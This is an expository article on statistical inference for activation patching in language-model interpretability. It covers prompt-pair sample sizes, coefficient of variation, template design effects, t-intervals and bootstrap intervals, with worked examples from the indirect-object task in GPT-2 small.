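# Statistical inference for activation patching: sample size, confidence intervals and significance tests

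## What a patching experiment measures and why its result is an estimate

Activation patching is a method for finding out which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies an internal value from that run into a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out, and is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Published results are usually averages over a set of prompts, so they are statistical estimates whose error depends on the number of prompts.

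The networks here are language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A model keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. The vectors computed in this process are called activations. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

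### One prompt, three runs

The most familiar test case is indirect object identification, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", since John is the giver.

A patching experiment needs a second prompt that changes the right answer and as little else as possible. If we replace the second "John" with "Mary", Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John". The original is the clean prompt, the altered one is the corrupted prompt, and together they form a prompt pair. The experiment then has three runs, illustrated here with made-up figures.

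1. **Clean run.** The researcher feeds in the clean prompt, stores the activations and records the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Say it is 3.4.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt and stores its activations too. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, comes out at −3.0.
3. **Patched run.** The clean prompt goes in again, but when the computation reaches one chosen attention head, the researcher overwrites that head's output with its value from the corrupted run. Every later layer recomputes from the altered value. The logit difference is now 2.6.

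The head's patching effect on that pair is 2.6 − 3.4 = −0.8. The head evidently carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but far from all of it.

Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one is called noising. Many experiments instead use denoising, which copies from the clean run into the corrupted one, to look for activations that restore the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use denoising and divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If a patch raised the logit difference from −3.0 to −1.4 and the gap between the runs was 6.4, the score would be 1.6 / 6.4 = 0.25. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) describes this normalised form as standard.

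The two directions of patching can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why with a toy circuit in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. Real models contain the second kind of circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead.

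One reason to measure the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary" is that some heads raise the logits of all names alike. These heads matter for predicting a name but not for choosing between these two, and the subtraction cancels their effect. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the logit difference is roughly linear in what each component adds to the residual stream, whereas the same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that merely damages the model can increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, and so look like an improvement.

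### Components, edges and circuits

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can patch, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one layer and position. An edge is a connection through which one component's output feeds another's input. Patching an edge changes the input to the receiving component and leaves the sender's other connections unchanged. A model has many more edges than components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

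A circuit is a subset of a model's components and edges that researchers claim carries out a task. To check the claim, they patch everything outside the circuit and compare the output with that of the unpatched model. Faithfulness measures how closely the two match. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the indirect-object task. The full model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness of 87%. Wang and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, while Conmy and colleagues used activations from the matching corrupted prompt.

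Exact patching needs one extra run per component per prompt, so large searches often use attribution patching instead. This method multiplies the gradient of the output metric with respect to an activation (how fast the metric changes as the activation changes) by the difference between the corrupted and clean values. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, report that it takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It assumes that the model's response is linear between the two values, which is often false. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the approximation with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error ranged from about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, and was 18% for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023),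 in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a version for edges, called edge attribution patching (EAP), and found that its scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact scores on a task about Python documentation. A later variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients along a path between the two prompts to handle nonlinearity better.

### From one pair to a cell in a heatmap

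One pair might be peculiar. Perhaps "Mary" is an unusually common name, or drinks and stores go together in some way that helps. So the experimenter builds many pairs, repeats the patch on each, and averages. Five invented pairs for the head above might look like this:

| Prompt pair | Clean logit difference | Patched logit difference | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, store | 3.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
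| Alice and Tom, park | 4.1 | 2.8 | −1.3 |
| Sarah and Mark, office | 2.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Emma and Paul, school | 3.8 | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Laura and James, station | 3.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **2.7** | **−0.8** |

A paper would plot the −0.8 in the bottom row. Repeating the procedure for the residual stream at every layer and position gives a grid of averages, which papers show as a heatmap with layers along one side and positions along the other. The Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens if the comma counts as one, so in a 12-layer model the grid has 168 cells. With 500 pairs, the number Zhang and Nanda used for their indirect-object experiments on attention heads, filling the grid takes 84,000 patched runs. Each position must also have the same grammatical role in every prompt. Position 10 holds the second "John" here but may hold a verb in a differently worded sentence, so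 the experimenter must either keep the wording fixed or align the prompts by grammatical role.

### Where the randomness comes from

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set out the statistical reading of all this. Write e for the component, x for the clean prompt and x_corr for the corrupted one. The patching effect is then

S(e, x, x_corr) = metric in the patched run − metric in the clean run.

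For a fixed pair, this number has no measurement noise. The model is deterministic, so running the same three passes again gives the same −0.8, apart from hardware rounding.

Randomness enters with the choice of pairs. The five in the table are a handful out of thousands that the experimenter could have written, and another five would have given another average. What the experimenter wants is the mean effect, the expected value of S over the whole population of pairs:

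μ(e) = E[ S(e, x, x_corr) ], with the pair (x, x_corr) drawn from the population.

The average over a dataset estimates μ(e). The estimate is less precise when S varies more from pair to pair. Méloux and colleagues found standard deviations often near half the mean, even with exact patching.

The pair is therefore the unit to count. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies this rule strictly. It counts only unique matched pairs of inputs, does not treat repeated runs of the same sequence as new data, and gives no sampling interval for a condition with only one unique pair. Some interventions are themselves random, for instance when the corruption consists of random noise. For these, the paper first averages 12 repetitions and treats the spread among them as simulation error, separate from the variation due to sampling prompts.

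Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, but their attribution score averages absolute values instead. If a head has an effect of +1 on half the prompt pairs and −1 on the other half, its contribution is 0 by their definition, but its mean absolute effect is 1. Adding more prompts won't remove this difference, because the two are different quantities to estimate.

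### Naming the population

An average can serve as an estimate only if the population it describes is specified. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and found a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. The sampling error is negligible with so many prompts, but the mean describes only prompts made from those templates. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again ("Mary had a good day"), the mean logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases instead of under 1%.

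The 100,000 random draws can therefore be treated as a sample from at least two populations. They are an excellent sample of the prompts that these 15 templates and lists of names can produce. As a sample of all the ways English can pose this problem, they amount to only 15 wordings that the researchers chose by hand, and adding more names would not change that. An interval around a patching result covers only the population that the experimenter sampled, so a paper that reports one should name that population. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise say that patching results in general hold for a distribution of prompts and imply nothing about the model's behaviour outside it.

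*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is a good example of how to report what an interval covers. Some of its rates pool 1,620,000 trials, but those trials share only 90 ordered pairs of positions. The paper states that its ordinary intervals describe sampling over trials, and it also reports intervals from a bootstrap over positions, which redraws the positions with replacement many times and recomputes the rate each time.

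The corrupted prompt is part of the population too. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that it "essentially defines the task". When the second "John" becomes "Mary", patching traces which name is the indirect object and where it appears. When it becomes "Alice", no name appears twice, so patching picks up the parts of the model that respond to a repeated name.

### Five statistical terms

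The effects in the table have a standard deviation of 0.43, which measures the spread among single pairs.

The **standard error** is the typical distance between the sample average and the mean effect across repeated samples of the same size. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, here 0.43 / √5 ≈ 0.19. Halving it therefore takes four times as many pairs.

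A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated from the sample by a method whose ranges contain the true mean effect in 95% of repeated samples. For the five pairs, a textbook calculation gives an interval of roughly −1.3 to −0.3.

The **null hypothesis** is the claim that a test tries to reject. In patching it is usually that the component's mean effect is zero.

The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In the example, the p-value is about 0.014.

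**Power** is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when there is a real effect of a stated size. It rises with the number of pairs and falls as the effects vary more.

### What more prompts cannot fix

All five terms concern sampling error. Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from what they call robustness, the sensitivity of a result to the experimenter's choice of corruption, metric and other settings. Whole circuits change with both the sample and these settings, but adding more pairs reduces only the sampling error.

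Zhang and Nanda show that the result can depend heavily on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, they looked for the MLP layers involved in recalling facts. Corrupting the subject with random noise produced a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in another subject did. On the indirect-object task, they missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output when they corrupted the second mention of the giver, but almost every technique found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

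The metric can hide a component for purely arithmetical reasons. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small pushes against the right answer, and this is detectable with logit difference but not with probability. In Zhang and Nanda's denoising runs, the corrupted prompt had already cut the right name's probability to 0.03 on average. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could have an average effect below −0.03. The detection threshold was about −0.027, so head 11.10, which scored −0.022, was missed. Averaging over 50,000 prompts instead of 500 would not have changed the −0.03 limit.

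*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit depends on whether one patches components or edges and on the kind of replacement value. Faithfulness is also substantially higher when one computes a percentage for each prompt and then averages than when one averages first and then computes the percentage. Each of these versions has its own population mean, so with more data their confidence intervals would narrow around different values.

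Attribution patching adds a different kind of error, because its estimates can be wrong about a quantity that has a single right answer, the exact patching effect. Random errors would cancel over many prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors mostly do not cancel, because a component's error tends to have the same sign from prompt to prompt. They used exact measurements on a few calibration prompts to estimate each component's typical error and subtract it, which cut the error of average effects on a factual-completion task by 75% to 79%. A narrow confidence interval around an uncorrected attribution score may therefore be centered on the wrong value.

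## How many prompts an experiment needs

The number of prompt pairs an experiment needs depends on how much the patching effect varies from pair to pair and on what the researcher wants to show. Twenty pairs may be plenty to show that an attention head matters but far too few to show that it matters more than the head next to it.

### How much effects vary from prompt to prompt

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the absolute value of their mean. The five invented effects for the Mary and John head have a standard deviation of 0.43 and a mean of −0.8, so their CV is 0.54. If the effects follow a bell curve, a component with a CV of 0.5 moves the output in the same direction on about 98% of prompts. This falls to 84% at a CV of 1 and 69% at a CV of 2.

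Méloux and colleagues measured CVs in GPT-2 small by patching every edge exactly on every prompt pair in a dataset. They calculated each edge's CV from the mean and standard deviation of its effects across the pairs, and it was often close to 0.5. When they instead used scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast gradient approximation, the CV often exceeded 1. EAP generally gave smaller means and standard deviations than exact patching, but the means shrank proportionally more.

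The measurements cover two tasks, indirect object identification and Greater-Than. Greater-Than tests whether the model, given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17", assigns higher probability to continuations above 43. In its text, the paper describes its main plot as showing the indirect-object task, but the plot's caption lists Greater-Than. The limitations section lists both tasks, and an appendix has a second plot labelled as the indirect-object one. For larger models the paper has only approximate scores, because patching every edge exactly took too much compute.

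Each of these CVs measures how much a single edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The relative standard error of the mean effect is the CV divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs, so with 100 pairs and a CV of 0.5 the standard error is 5% of the mean. The CV can be far above 0.5 for a component whose mean effect is close to zero, because the mean is the denominator. The higher CV for EAP reflects both real differences between prompts and the approximation's own errors, so it doesn't show that the components themselves behave less consistently.

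### Measuring, detecting and ranking

Suppose the aim is to measure a mean effect μ to within 10%. A 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, and the standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the effects. Setting 1.96σ/√n equal to r|μ|, where r is the relative margin, and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × CV / r)².

With a relative margin of r = 10%, an experiment needs 97 prompts if the CV is 0.5, 385 if it is 1 and 1,537 if it is 2. For weak components, 10% of a mean near zero is a very strict target, so it is better to fix an absolute margin d and use n = (1.96σ/d)². Measuring the example head to within 0.05 logits, whatever its mean, would take 285 prompts.

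Detecting an effect means only showing that the mean is not zero. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the average lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true mean has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The mean must therefore equal about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = (z_α/2 + z_power)² × CV².

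Here z_α/2 is 1.96 at a significance level of 0.05 and rises as the test becomes stricter, and z_power is 0.84. A component with a CV of 1 needs 8 prompts. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would usually divide 0.05 by 144 to keep false positives rare, which raises z_α/2 to 3.58 and the number of prompts needed to 20.

| Aim | CV 0.5 | CV 1 | CV 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the mean to within 10% | 97 | 385 | 1,537 |
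| Measure the mean to within 20% | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| Detect the effect, one test | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Detect the effect, 144 heads tested | 5 | 20 | 79 |
| Detect the effect, 32,491 edges tested | 8 | 32 | 128 |

The detection rows are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known, when the researcher must estimate it from the same few prompts. Correcting for this with the t distribution raises the entry of 8 to 10 and the entry of 20 to about 26. The entry of 2 is too low to take literally. In the last row, moving from 144 heads to all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small multiplies the number of tests by more than 200 but the number of prompts by only 1.6. That figure assumes that averages follow the normal distribution far into its tail, which may not be true with a few dozen prompts.

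Ranking heads takes many more prompts than detecting an effect. Suppose two heads have mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9. The researcher can patch both on the same prompts and test the difference between their effects on each prompt, which has a mean of 0.1. If this difference has a standard deviation of 1, its CV is 10 and the detection formula gives about 785 prompts.

Using the same prompts for both heads already reduces the number needed here. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If each head's effects have a standard deviation of 1 and the two correlate at 0.5, the difference also has a standard deviation of 1. Separate prompts for each head would double the variance of the difference, and the comparison would need 1,570 prompts per head. At a correlation of 0.9, 157 shared prompts would be enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars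 to Evals*, applies the same paired formula to language model benchmarks. In his worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes 969 questions.

Detecting a strong component takes far fewer prompts than measuring its effect precisely or ranking it. At a CV of 1, measuring the effect to within 10% takes almost 50 times as many prompts as detecting it, and separating the two heads takes almost 100 times as many. This matters for circuit discovery because a method that keeps the highest-scoring edges has to rank them. A few dozen prompts are enough to reliably keep an edge that is far above the cutoff. But if two edges near the cutoff have means that differ by a hundredth of the standard deviation of their difference, ordering them reliably takes about 78,500 prompts.

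When the number of prompts is already fixed, a researcher can use the detection formula to find the smallest mean effect the experiment can reliably detect. With 500 pairs, a single test has 80% power to detect a mean of 2.8/√500, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Power is lower for smaller effects, so a researcher who cares about those can tell before running the experiment that it may well miss them.

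Miller's formula has one more term, for the randomness in a model's sampled answers. Most patching experiments don't need it, because a fixed pair always gives the same effect, but it matters when the corruption is random noise. The variance of a prompt's score is then the variance between prompts plus 1/K of the noise variance, where K is the number of noise draws, so more draws reduce only the second part. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, but no value of K would bring it below 6.6.

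All of this assumes that the effect is spread over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components whose effect was large on only one clean prompt, for example because they responded to a particular name. If a component has the same effect on a fraction p of prompts and none on the rest, its CV is √((1 − p)/p). For a name that appears in 1% of prompts, the CV is about 10, and the formula gives a sample size of almost 780 prompts. A screen with 26 random prompts has only a 23% chance of including the name at all. Grouping the prompts by name is a better way to find such components than adding more prompts at random.

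### Prompts that share a template

The formulas above apply to independent prompts. Prompts from one template differ only in names, places and objects, so patching tends to have similar effects on them. If the head has an unusually large effect on one "went to the store" prompt, it probably has a large effect on the next one, so the second prompt adds less information than the first.

Suppose a dataset has n prompts, with m from each template, and the effects of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of ρ. Each prompt then has m − 1 relatives whose deviations from the mean tend to go the same way as its own. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

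variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The second factor is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. With 100 prompts from 5 templates, m is 20. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 100 prompts are about as informative as 15 independent ones.

Adding more names helps little, because as m grows, the effective number of prompts approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 17 in this example. A million prompts from those five templates would give about as much precision as 17 independent ones. Only new templates would raise the limit.

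The value of 0.3 is illustrative, but benchmark data suggest it is reasonable. Miller compared standard errors that allow for related questions with naive ones that treat the questions as independent. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. If all groups were the same size, these ratios would imply within-group correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These figures are for benchmark scores, and patching effects within a template could be more or less correlated.

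Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. An experimenter who plans with a standard error half its true size will collect a quarter of the data needed.

Prompts can share names as well as templates. In an indirect-object dataset, "Mary" may appear in every template, and if a head reacts strongly to "Mary", results for prompts containing that name will be correlated across templates. The design effect above covers only one kind of grouping. If names matter as much as templates do, a calculation that groups only by template still overstates the effective number of prompts.

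### When the templates are a sample too

Whether the correction applies depends on the claim. Psychologists have faced the same question. In 1973 Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, using a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman had proposed in 1964. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment and applies the argument to claims about GPT-4. In it, one experimenter wants to show that people score higher on some measure for nouns than for verbs. The experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds a significant difference. A second experimenter, who believes the opposite, picks other words and finds a significant difference in the other direction.

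Both results can be correct for the words used. Each experimenter allowed for differences between people but treated the words as if no others existed. In statistical terms, they treated the words as a fixed effect when they were a random effect, which varies from one draw to the next. Testing more people would have made both experimenters more confident in their contradictory conclusions.

In a patching experiment, names and objects are like the people in Clark's example and templates are like the words. The variance of effects splits into a part between templates, σ_T², and a part within them, σ_W². With k templates and n prompts in all, the variance of the average is

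σ_T²/k + σ_W²/n.

This is the design-effect formula in another form, with ρ equal to σ_T² divided by the total variance. If the claim is only about the k templates in the dataset, σ_T² drops out, because anyone repeating the experiment would use the same templates, so they add no sampling error. Hundreds of prompts from five templates can then give a very precise answer, provided each template supplies the same number of prompts. If the claim is about how the model identifies indirect objects in English, the templates are a sample of possible wordings, so the σ_T² term stays.

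Treating prompts from the same template as independent can greatly inflate the false-positive rate. For example, a head's effect might be positive in some templates and negative in others, with an average of zero over all possible wordings. Suppose a researcher tests the head on 20 prompts from each of 5 templates and treats the 100 effects as independent. With ρ = 0.3, the true standard error is 2.6 times the calculated one, and a test at the 5% level would falsely reject a mean of zero about 45% of the time. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments on linguistic materials and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate can be at least 10 times the intended level.

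Not every psychologist accepted Clark's remedy. According to Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues replied in 1999 that experimenters rarely draw words at random. They match the words across conditions, and careful matching removes most of the bias that Clark worried about. Forster and Dickinson also found that Clark's tests are very conservative when items differ little, so they would miss real effects.

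Prompt pairs already have this kind of matching. The patched and unpatched runs use the same template, so a wording that makes the task easy for the model raises both logit differences and largely cancels out. However, matching cannot cancel a difference in the patching effect itself, which arises when a head matters much more in one template than in another. Such differences seem likely, since Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different templates tend to activate different circuits. It is therefore sensible to measure ρ on the patching effects, not on the model's logit differences, and to base the size of the correction on that measurement.

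Later work in psychology and linguistics mostly uses mixed-effects models, which estimate both kinds of variation together. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recommends these models for language model evaluation. They can also account for names and templates at once, although three or four templates are too few to estimate variation between templates well.

### Pilot runs

The formulas require a standard deviation and a correlation that aren't known in advance, but a pilot run can provide rough estimates. Miller recommends estimating the variances from earlier data and, where questions come in groups, sampling whole groups so that the similarity within them can be estimated too. For patching, this means using several templates with several prompts each, because σ_T² can't be estimated from a single template.

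Suppose a pilot for the example head uses ten templates with four prompts each. The effects have a variance of 0.12 within each template, and the ten template averages have a variance of 0.08. Noise from averaging only four prompts accounts for 0.12/4 = 0.03 of that 0.08. The remaining 0.05 estimates σ_T², so ρ is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.12), or about 0.3.

The researcher now wants the mean effect of −0.8 to within 10%, as a claim about wordings in general. Three designs would achieve this:

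| Prompts per template | Templates needed | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 |
| 4 | 49 | 196 |
| 20 | 34 | 680 |

Using one prompt per template takes the fewest patched runs, while using 20 means writing the fewest templates. The experiment needs at least 31 templates, however many prompts each one has. Adding names to the ten templates from the pilot can't bring the margin much below 17%.

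Pilot estimates are noisy. With 20 independent prompts and a true CV of 1, the estimated CV has a standard error of about 27%. The required number of prompts grows with the square of the CV, so an estimate of that number can easily be off by half. The largest component average in the pilot is also probably an overestimate, so planning the main experiment around that component makes the CV too low and the experiment too small. It is safer to take only the standard deviation σ from the pilot, decide on the smallest effect δ worth detecting, and use n = 7.85σ²/δ² for a single test.

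Simulation can replace the formulas when the effects are far from normally distributed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many test items a comparison needs either by formula or by simulating experiments, and the simulation can account for items that are hard for both models. A patching researcher could do something similar by drawing whole templates from the pilot with replacement, running the planned test on each simulated dataset, and counting how often the result is significant. If the pilot had very few templates, the simulated datasets would still be a poor guide to templates outside it.

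### More prompts or more components

With exact patching and a fixed amount of compute, testing more components means using fewer prompts. Patching all 144 heads on 385 prompts takes 55,440 patched runs. Patching all edges takes far more compute. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per edge per prompt, or 6.3 million passes for 32,491 edges and 97 prompts.

Since detection needs fewer prompts than measurement, it makes sense to work in two stages. A researcher could patch all 144 heads on 26 prompts, which takes 3,744 runs, and then measure the five strongest on 385 new prompts, which takes another 1,925. The total is about a tenth of the runs needed to measure every head to the same precision. The second stage should use new prompts because the selection favours heads that happened to score high on the first set. Both prompt counts assume independent prompts and a CV of 1, and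 both rise if the prompts share a template.

Kramár and colleagues describe a version that alternates between the stages. In each round, it uses one more prompt pair to patch every component not yet measured on all pairs. It then ranks these components by their average effect size so far and measures the top few on every pair. It sets this number to the number of components divided by the number of pairs, which splits the computation about equally between searching and measuring. The method finds strong components early if their effects appear on many pairs, but it may take a long time to find one that responds to a single name.

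Kramár and colleagues also describe a method that patches many components at once. Each run draws a random prompt pair and a random set of components, patches the whole set and records the total effect. A component's estimated effect is the average total effect over runs that patched it minus the average over runs that did not. Every run thus contributes to the estimate for every component, and the compute required does not have to grow in proportion to the number of prompt pairs. They recommend this method for distributions of prompts when normal patching would take too much compute.

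The estimate is unbiased only if the effects of components are additive. Backup heads break this assumption, since disabling them together with the heads they replace does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The effects of the other components in each set also add noise, which only more runs can average out.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs three passes per prompt pair to score all edges. Even at a CV of 2, where a 10% margin requires 1,537 prompts, it takes about 4,600 passes, over a thousand times fewer than exact patching with 97 prompts. Sampling error is therefore rarely a good reason to avoid EAP. The stronger reason is that its average can converge to a value far from the exact effect.

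### Experiments that vary the number of prompts

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) ran three circuit-discovery methods on datasets of different sizes. The task was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and each circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges. ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, tests edges one at a time with exact patching. EAP ranks them by gradient scores. Edge Pruning, the paper's own method, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

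The paper scores each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. Zero means the circuit predicts exactly what the full model does.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

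ACDC and Edge Pruning improved a little with more prompts. Going from 200 to 400 prompts lowered ACDC's divergence by 0.04 but raised its running time from about 5 to 11 hours on one H100 GPU. Going from 200 to 100,000 lowered Edge Pruning's divergence by 0.05. Its running time rose by only about 10%, from 2,756 to 3,042 seconds, because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same.

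EAP became slightly worse when the number of prompts rose from 200 to 100,000. If sampling error had been its main problem, the extra prompts should have helped a great deal, since 500 times as many prompts shrink the standard error of each edge's score by a factor of 22. The more likely causes are the gradient approximation and the practice of scoring edges one by one and then combining those with the highest scores. The choice of method made a far larger difference than the number of prompts, as Edge Pruning with 200 prompts did much better than EAP with 100,000.

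These figures are weak evidence about how many prompts are enough. The table has only three sample sizes, with none between 400 and 100,000, and does not show how much each divergence would change with a fresh set of 200 prompts. A difference of 0.04 might come from the choice of prompts alone. KL divergence also measures how well a circuit performs, and two circuits can perform equally well while containing different edges. Finding a good circuit may therefore take far fewer prompts than finding the same circuit twice.

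Other studies of stability keep the number of prompts fixed and vary which prompts they use. Wu and colleagues draw four sets of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts for each task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, uses 256 prompts to find a circuit and 256 to evaluate it in its standard setup, and repeats the discovery on three resampled datasets. For independent prompts and a CV of 1, the average has a margin of about 12% with 256 prompts and about 6% with 1,000. Both sample sizes are ample for detecting strong edges. To separate the two heads with means of 1.0 and 0.9, 256 prompts are enough if the difference between their effects has a standard deviation of at most about 0.57, and 1,000 are enough if it is at most about 1.13.

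The indirect-object dataset of Bhaskar and colleagues has 30 templates, and the test prompts come from the same templates. The comparison therefore shows how well the circuits generalize to new names and objects in familiar sentences. If ρ is 0.3, 200 prompts spread evenly over 30 templates give about as much information about possible wordings as 74 independent prompts, and 100,000 prompts give about as much as 100.

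## Confidence intervals for a single patching effect

Putting a confidence interval around a patching result takes no further model runs, only the list of effects on individual prompt pairs. Suppose a researcher patches one attention head by denoising on ten prompt pairs, each with its own sentence template, and gets these invented effects in logits:

1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.3, 2.9, 0.9, 1.1, 0.6, 1.4, 0.3

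The average, 1.10, estimates the head's mean effect. The standard 95% interval around it runs from about 0.56 to 1.64.

### Standard deviation, standard error and the t-interval

The ten effects have a standard deviation of 0.757, which gives a standard error of 0.239 when divided by √10. The standard deviation measures how much the effect varies across prompts, so it would stay near 0.757 however many pairs the researcher added. The standard error measures uncertainty in the mean effect and would fall to about 0.024 with 1,000 pairs. Error bars for the two look alike in a plot, so the researcher has to state in the caption which kind they are. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state this and explain how they calculated the bars.

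The t-interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error:

1.10 ± 2.262 × 0.239 = 0.56 to 1.64.

The multiplier would be 1.96 if the researcher knew the true standard deviation, but 0.757 is an estimate from ten pairs and may well be too low. The t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the number of pairs: 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100. With 1.96, the interval would be 0.63 to 1.57. If effects follow a bell curve, intervals calculated with 1.96 from ten pairs contain the true mean about 92% of the time instead of 95%.

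The interval estimates the average effect, but it is often misread as containing the effects on 95% of prompts. In the example, three of the ten effects lie outside it, and with 1,000 pairs it would narrow to about 1.05 to 1.15 and exclude the effects on most prompts. A range for the effect on one new prompt must account for the spread among prompts as well as the uncertainty in the average. The textbook formula for such a range gives −0.7 to 2.9 here. The data therefore show clearly that the head matters on average, but not whether it helps on every prompt.

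### The bootstrap

The t-interval works for averages. The bootstrap also works for many statistics that have no simple formula, such as ratios, and it goes like this:

1. Draw ten prompt pairs at random from the ten in the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Average their effects. One draw might be 0.8, 0.8, 1.5, 0.3, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.6, 1.4, 0.3, with an average of 0.88.
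3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% percentile interval, here about 0.71 to 1.59.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages is the bootstrap standard error. Ideally, the researcher would draw many fresh datasets from the population and see how much the average varies. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that the bootstrap draws from the sample instead, using it as a substitute for the unknown population. The resampled averages therefore centre on the observed average, 1.10, rather than on the true mean effect, so taking more resamples measures the uncertainty of that estimate more exactly but doesn't improve the estimate itself.

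Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples are enough for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. Hesterberg considers 1,000 adequate for rough work but recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters, because computers are now much faster. In the example, the upper limit would typically change by about 0.02 between runs of 1,000 resamples and by less than 0.01 between runs of 10,000. Resampling only averages stored numbers, so there is little reason to use fewer.

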